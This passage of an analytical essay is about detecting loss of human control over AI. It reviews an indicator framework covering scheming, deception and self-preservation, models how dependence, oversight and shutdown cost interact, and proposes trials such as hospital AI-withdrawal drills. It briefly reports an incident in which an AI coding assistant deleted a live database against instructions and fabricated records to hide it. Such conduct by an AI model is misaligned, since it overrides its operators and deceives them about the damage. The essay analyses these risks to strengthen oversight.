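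People also react to what they measure. Managers who saw a slower recovery might hire another doctor, whereas a propeller does not repair itself when the autocorrelation rises. The managers might also stop publishing the figure or schedule outages for quiet days. A warning in society changes the system it describes, which helps safety but makes it harder to test whether the warning was right.

### Does anyone watch the variables together?

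In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a list of indicators meant to give early warning of a loss of control over AI. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) use a method that intelligence services developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance which signs would precede the event, then look for those signs. The list is based on interviews, two crisis exercises and four closed meetings of AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

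The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing an aim not intended in training) and drift in a model's behaviour over time. Warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where people can no longer restore control without destructive measures. The lower levels depend on how often an indicator appears and whether it appears in tests or in real use. Combinations of indicators first count at Level 3, where one criterion is two or more in the same system or context. The criteria for Level 4 include three or more in a single case.

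The framework combines indicators by counting them, but it doesn't assess whether one causes another. The indicators also overlap, because deceiving an operator is usually part of scheming. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions and made up more than 4,000 user records to hide it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as three indicators (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming), but they also call it isolated and quickly contained. The wording of the levels leaves unclear whether Level 4, "severe", requires one criterion or several. The incident meets Level 4 if one is enough, but may not if several must hold. The paper doesn't state which level applies today.

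All seven indicators describe what AI systems do, and none measures dependence, oversight capacity or shutdown cost. The paper does say, though, that loss of control will probably come gradually, and it mentions the danger that companies and armies will grow too dependent on automation. A hospital whose AI behaved perfectly would stay at Level 0 even if nobody there could read a scan.

The omission also affects the indicators on the list, since people can record deception only if they notice it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make this point about poor and conflict-ridden countries, where AI may mislead officials for a long time because few people can check it. It also applies to rich organisations, where a flat count of incidents would be as ambiguous as the software company's flat revert rate.

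The invented example suggests how a joint measure might differ from a count of warnings. Suppose each variable has a monitor that turns red at 90% of its threshold. Dependence turns red in year 3.6, when oversight is at 51% of its threshold and shutdown cost is at 45%. The average of the three is 62%, which would not cause alarm. A rule that requires two red monitors would trigger a response only after dependence had tipped and the cascade had begun.

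A better test would be whether each variable could withstand the tipping of its neighbour. By that test, oversight turns red in year 3.1, when its pressure passes 0.17, although its own indicator is only at 44%. That is six months before dependence would turn red and eleven months before dependence tips. But the 0.17 threshold depends on a coupling strength of d = 0.1, so nobody could say where to set the alarm without an estimate of that strength.

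## Can the coupling be identified from data?

Setting that alarm requires a value for d. The lake equation shows why rising trends in AI use cannot provide one, even with perfect measurements of every variable.

### One trend, two explanations

Let x₁ be dependence and x₂ the loss of oversight. AI capability, c, pushes both of them, and dependence also pushes x₂ through a link of strength d:

dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₁³ + c

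dx₂/dt = x₂ − x₂³ + s·c + d·(x₁ + 1)

Here s is the direct effect of capability on oversight, which exists if, for example, better AI is harder to follow. If capability changes slowly, both variables stay close to their resting states, where the right-hand sides are zero.

Now let c rise by a small amount. For each unit of c, the direct pressure on oversight rises by s. Dependence moves by some amount χ for each unit of c, so the link adds d·χ. The loss of oversight then grows until the pull back towards health balances the new pressure. That pull is 3x₂² − 1 for each unit of movement, the same as the recovery rate. The result is

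slope of x₂ against c = (s + d·χ) / (3x₂² − 1)

An observer can measure the slope and χ, and estimate the recovery rate by watching small disturbances die away. Together these determine the sum s + d·χ but not d itself, because a strong direct effect with no link can produce the same sum as a weaker direct effect with a link.

Near the healthy state, both recovery rates are 2 and χ is 0.5. If the observed slope is 0.3, then s + 0.5·d = 0.6. The table shows two of the many pairs of s and d that satisfy this equation.

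| | Capability does everything | Capability and a link |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, s | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Link, d | 0 | 0.2 |
| Slope at the start | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dependence tips at | c = 0.385 | c = 0.385 |
| Oversight tips at | c = 0.64 | c = 0.385, straight after dependence |

With the link, oversight fails at the same level of capability at which dependence tips, whereas without it capability has to rise by another two thirds before oversight fails.

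In principle, the two cases differ before anything tips, because dependence accelerates as it nears its threshold and a link would pass some of that acceleration on to oversight. But the difference is tiny until late. At c = 0.17, the two values of x₂ differ by 0.002. At c = 0.357, when dependence is 93% of the way to its threshold, they differ by 0.02, while x₂ has moved by about 0.14 in total. Even a measurement precise enough to detect this difference would not show which case holds, because the direct effect of capability might also grow as AI improves.

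A change that affects only dependence can distinguish d = 0.2 from d = 0. Suppose a hospital cuts its dependence by 0.2 while capability stays the same. With d = 0.2, the loss of oversight eventually shrinks by 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02, and with d = 0 it does not change. The direct effect s does not enter the calculation.

The change has to last long enough for oversight to adjust, though. If one unit of time is a year, oversight completes 86% of this adjustment within a year but less than 4% within a week. A short AI outage could therefore leave oversight almost unchanged even if the link were strong.

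Small accidents can serve the same purpose as a deliberate change, provided that they affect one variable at a time and someone records them. Fang and colleagues describe simulations in which an upstream system passed its slowing fluctuations to a downstream one that was far from its own threshold. These fluctuations would mislead anyone watching the downstream system for warnings, but they are what a researcher needs to estimate d.

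### The school test scores

Park and colleagues ran into the same kind of problem when they fitted their equation for human capability to data to find its learning rate, α, and its forgetting rate, β. They used mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, where the average fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. In place of delegation, they used the share of people with smartphones and mobile internet, which rose from under 5% to 90%.

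The equation fitted the seven averages closely, with a typical error of 2.5 points. But learning rates anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.1 fitted about equally well, probably because a falling average shows only that forgetting outweighed learning, not how fast either was.

They then fitted 15 countries together, using 102 scores and each country's own internet use, which ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden in 2022. This gave a learning rate of 0.013 (confidence interval 0.008 to 0.038) and a forgetting rate of 0.004. With these rates, a country that scores 500 improves if fewer than about 55% of its people are online and declines if more are. The extra countries helped because scores in countries with few internet users mainly reflect how fast students learn, and scores in countries with many mainly reflect how fast they forget. Indonesia and Turkey made modest gains, while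 Finland and Sweden declined steeply.

The interval for α is still wide enough that the minimum practice quota, β/(α + β), ranges from about a tenth to a third of all tasks. Those two quotas would be very different rules for a hospital to follow.

I also doubt that these are rates for AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the fit describes students who had phones but no chatbot, and they may not have been using their phones to do any mathematics for them.

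Park and colleagues name COVID-19, curriculum reforms, and demographic and economic trends as other possible causes. They reply that scores had already fallen to 489 by 2018, and that any rival cause would have to follow internet use across 15 countries on three continents. The first reply covers only 11 of the 28 points lost, because the other 17 were lost between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. The second is stronger, but internet use correlates with wealth and rose nearly everywhere, so a rival cause could plausibly have done the same. Park and colleagues accept that observational data cannot establish the cause.

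The paper's comparison with simpler models is weaker than it looks. It uses a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. The paper's equation scores 521 with three parameters, an exponential decline scores 547 with 16, and a separate straight line for each country scores 541 with 30. But 15 of the exponential model's parameters are starting levels, one for each country. The paper's equation also needs these starting levels, and the count of three seems to leave them out. Counting them would add 15 × ln(102), or about 69, to its score and make it the worst of the three.

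The fit also tests only half of the loop. Park and colleagues took internet use as given, so falling capability could not raise it. Huang and Vishnoi showed for their own model that, without this feedback, skill has a single resting level and no threshold. A perfect fit to the school scores would be just as likely if falling capability never increased dependence.

### Can a computer find the link in a time series?

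*Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* (Runge, Bathiany and colleagues, 2019) reviews the main statistical methods used to look for causes in time series recorded without any intervention.

Granger causality is about prediction. Dependence "Granger-causes" a loss of oversight if past values of dependence improve a forecast of oversight beyond what past values of oversight and the other measured variables provide.

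Convergent cross mapping is designed for systems that follow fixed rules with little randomness. If dependence influences oversight, the history of oversight should contain traces of dependence. Researchers therefore try to reconstruct dependence from past values of oversight and check whether the reconstruction improves as they add data.

The most common causal-network methods start with a link between every pair of variables, then remove the link between any two that are unrelated once others are held fixed. For example, if dependence and oversight were unrelated across months with the same AI capability, these methods would remove the link between them.

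All three have had successes. Runge and colleagues show that simple correlation and a two-variable Granger test link every pair of regions in the tropical Pacific, while a causal-network method recovers the known pattern of winds. In Californian fisheries, a Granger test found only a false link, but cross mapping showed that sea temperature affects both sardines and anchovies. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) added time lags to cross mapping to help tell one-way from mutual influence, and applied the method to temperature and greenhouse gases in an Antarctic ice core.

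The closest climate parallel to the AI question is the link from the Atlantic circulation to the Amazon, whose sign experts could not agree on. Högner, Di Capua and colleagues (2025), in *Causal pathway from AMOC to Southern Amazon rainforest indicates stabilising interaction*, applied a causal-network method to monthly records from 1982 to 2022 of Caribbean wind, rainfall, forest greenness and a pattern of sea temperatures that served as a proxy for the circulation's strength. Dry-season rain in the southern Amazon rose by 4.8% for each million cubic metres per second by which the circulation weakened, after a delay of two to four months. By their estimate, this has offset about 17% of the drying since 1982, so the link is stabilising.

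Before looking for links, they subtracted the long-term trend and the seasons from every series. As the derivation above explains, this was wise because global warming drives the trends in both systems. The remaining month-to-month fluctuations act like small accidents. The 17% figure relies on the assumption that four decades of slow weakening affect rain in the same way as these brief fluctuations.

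Forty years of monthly data were sometimes not enough to detect the links. When Högner and colleagues extended the records back to 1940 and searched each 40-year period, they found the links only in the later half of these periods. They suggest that satellites improved the data or that falling air pollution changed the links themselves. They also had to leave out deforestation, and warn against extending the result to a warmer climate.

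### What happens when the truth is known?

Simulations allow a stricter test, because the researcher decides whether a link exists. Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026), in *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, simulated ten years of weekly case counts for two viruses, one resembling influenza and one resembling another common winter virus. In some runs, infection with one virus changed the risk of catching the other, and in others it did not. In every run, both viruses spread more easily in winter, so they shared a driver, as dependence and oversight do.

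| Method | Found a link that existed | Found a link that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | 81% | 69% |
| Transfer entropy, a relative that allows curved relationships | 92% | 67% |
| Convergent cross mapping | 72% | 67% |
| Generalized additive models, a flexible form of regression | 85% | 28% |

If half of all pairs of viruses interacted, a positive Granger result would raise the probability that a given pair interacts from 50% to only 54%. A positive regression result would raise it to 76%, but the regression cannot show which virus affects the other. For the first three methods, the estimated strength of an interaction had little or no relation to its true strength, which the cascade hypothesis depends on. Kramer and colleagues note that infection data may not meet every assumption of these methods. Data on AI would violate more of those assumptions.

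Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, explain how such errors arise and give an example that closely fits the AI case. A hidden cause affects one variable after one step and another after two. The earlier variable then helps predict the later one, so a Granger test links them. If better AI raised dependence this year and made systems harder to check next year, the test would indicate that dependence erodes oversight even if it did not.

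Trends can also produce false positives. A steadily rising series and an unrelated curved one can each be reconstructed from the other, because the time can be worked out from either, so cross mapping finds causes in both directions. In Yuan and Shou's simulations of unconnected island populations, a common test that shuffles the data found a significant correlation in 30% to 92% of cases, when the rate should have been 5%. Cobey and Baskerville (2016), in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, found that the original form of cross mapping also links independent series that rise and fall at similar rates. Stricter criteria fixed this, but the method remained sensitive to noise.

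Averaging can even create the appearance of a loop. Runge and colleagues point out that when measurements are too far apart, a cause and its delayed effect appear to happen together, and one-way links can look circular. Yearly averages of dependence, oversight and shutdown cost might show the feedback loop that the hypothesis predicts only because a year is too long an interval.

According to Runge and colleagues, it is safer to infer that a link is absent than that one is present, because inferring absence does not require the researcher to have measured every common driver. With a short series, however, the analysis may miss a real link. *Biomonitoring 3.0*, a proposal for tracking ecosystems, treats links found by these methods as candidates until someone justifies the assumptions separately. The same treatment would suit any result for AI.

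### What AI data look like

Högner and colleagues had 492 monthly values for each variable. A monthly series on AI use that began with ChatGPT would have fewer than 50, and nearly every value would be higher than the one before. Removing the trend would leave little besides survey error, and errors in measuring dependence make its effect look smaller. If half of the remaining variation in measured dependence is error, the effect estimated by a simple regression will be half the true effect.

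Much of the information also comes from the firms themselves. Managers may not know what their staff use, and "using AI" can mean anything from one employee with a chatbot to a department that could not open without it. Reported use doesn't measure how much a firm would lose without AI.

Survey definitions also change. The US Census Bureau, which regularly asks a sample of firms whether they use AI, broadened its question in November 2025. Suppose the broader question raised the reported share of users from 10% to 17% overnight. Dependence would appear to jump while oversight stayed the same, which would count as evidence against a link in a statistical test. The Bureau could have avoided this problem by asking the same firms both questions for a few months. Without such an overlap, researchers can only analyse the two periods separately, which makes each series even shorter.

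Data from many organisations can partly make up for short records, as data from 15 countries did for Park and colleagues. A thousand hospitals that adopted AI in different years and for different reasons would be much more informative than one national average. The reasons for adoption matter, since a hospital that adopted AI early because it was short of doctors may have had weak oversight from the start.

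### Changing one variable at a time

Unlike climate scientists, organisations can deliberately change one variable and leave others alone for comparison. Each causal link in the loop needs its own experiment.

| Link | What a lottery would assign | What researchers would measure later |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence → oversight | The share of work that people must do without AI | How many planted errors people catch |
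| Oversight → shutdown cost | Training in checking, and a list of everything that uses the AI's output | The cost of a trial withdrawal |
| Shutdown cost → dependence | A paid contract with a standby supplier | How much new work managers hand to AI |

Practice requirements have a precedent in aviation, where, according to Park and colleagues, US regulators recommend more manual flying during quiet parts of a flight. An airline could test the effect of this advice by randomly assigning its bases different amounts of required manual flying. To avoid missing a loss of skill, the experiment would have to test pilots' awareness as well as their hand-flying. Studies that Park and colleagues cite found that airline pilots kept most of their hand-flying ability, but 38% failed basic tests of whether they knew what was happening around the aircraft.

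The standby contract tests the feedback from shutdown cost to dependence, and the result is hard to predict. The hypothesis implies that hospitals with a lower shutdown cost will build less on their current system. But a lower shutdown cost might instead make managers bolder, as insurance sometimes does, and so increase dependence.

Researchers can study outages and bans without having to arrange them. A failure at one vendor affects all its customers on the same day, however good their oversight is, so researchers could compare hospitals that depend on the vendor equally but check its work more or less carefully. This would be weaker evidence than random assignment, because hospitals that check carefully are probably better run in other ways. Most outages are also too short for skills to change, so researchers can use them to measure shutdown cost but not the effect of dependence on oversight.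 Bans last longer, but they usually affect a single organisation or have no good comparison group, though Italy's block on ChatGPT was an exception. Hospitals and vendors could agree in advance on what to record during an outage.

### A trial of withdrawal drills

The proposed effect of oversight on shutdown cost has the least evidence, and a hospital trial could test it. Suppose 60 radiology departments use the same vendor's AI drafts. A lottery picks 30 to begin a programme now, and the other 30 begin two years later. In the programme, doctors check drafts that contain planted errors and then learn which ones they missed. Each department also keeps a current list of the systems that use its drafts. Staffing and the number of scans that go through the AI stay the same.

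Every department, whether or not it is in the programme, switches its AI off for two days twice a year. A lottery assigns staggered dates, so that a reserve team of doctors can travel between departments to read the urgent scans. The 120 drills a year would take 240 working days, which one team could just cover.

| Variable | Measure |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Scans that the department's own doctors leave unread during a drill, as a share of the normal number |
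| Oversight capacity | Share of new planted errors that doctors catch in the AI's drafts |
| Shutdown cost | Hours and money spent on everything else that goes wrong in a drill, such as blank urgency flags |

Shutdown cost here leaves out the unread scans, which already count as dependence.

AI improves at the same pace for both groups, so comparing them in the same months removes the effect of capability from the result. The derivation requires this comparison, and a survey of trends cannot provide it.

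| Result after two years, in departments with the programme | What follows |
|---|---|
| They catch more errors, leave as many scans unread and spend less on each drill | Oversight lowers shutdown cost, as the hypothesis predicts |
| They catch more errors, leave as many scans unread and spend the same | This counts against the link |
| They catch more errors and leave fewer scans unread | The programme also reduced dependence, so the trial cannot separate the two |
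| They catch no more errors than the others | The programme failed, and the link is still untested |

"Spend the same" needs a definition before the trial starts. If spending varies between departments by about 30% of the average, 30 departments in each group give a margin of error of roughly 15% of that average. Finding no difference would then rule out savings larger than about 15%, but a weaker link could still exist.

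The trial would probably understate the link. Drills expose hidden connections in every department, including those outside the programme, so the two groups would become more alike. Hospitals that volunteer for drills are also likely to have good oversight already. And two years is too short to show the slow effects of staff turnover.

### Asking experts a better question

Nobody can run such a trial on an army or a national government, so estimates for those will have to come from experts, as they did in Kriegler's climate survey. AI experts could predict the results of the hospital trial before it ends, and researchers could then give more weight to those who predicted well when asking questions that no trial can answer. Skill at forecasting hospitals may not carry over to governments, but it is a better basis for weighting experts than their job titles.

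The wording of the questions matters as much as the choice of experts. An expert who has watched AI use rise while oversight fell has observed only the sum s + d·χ. If a survey asks how much oversight a government will lose as it comes to depend on AI, the answers will include the direct effect of better AI. The question has to hold capability fixed: "Two ministries use the same AI system, and one relies on it for twice as much of its work. How many more of the system's mistakes will that ministry miss?"
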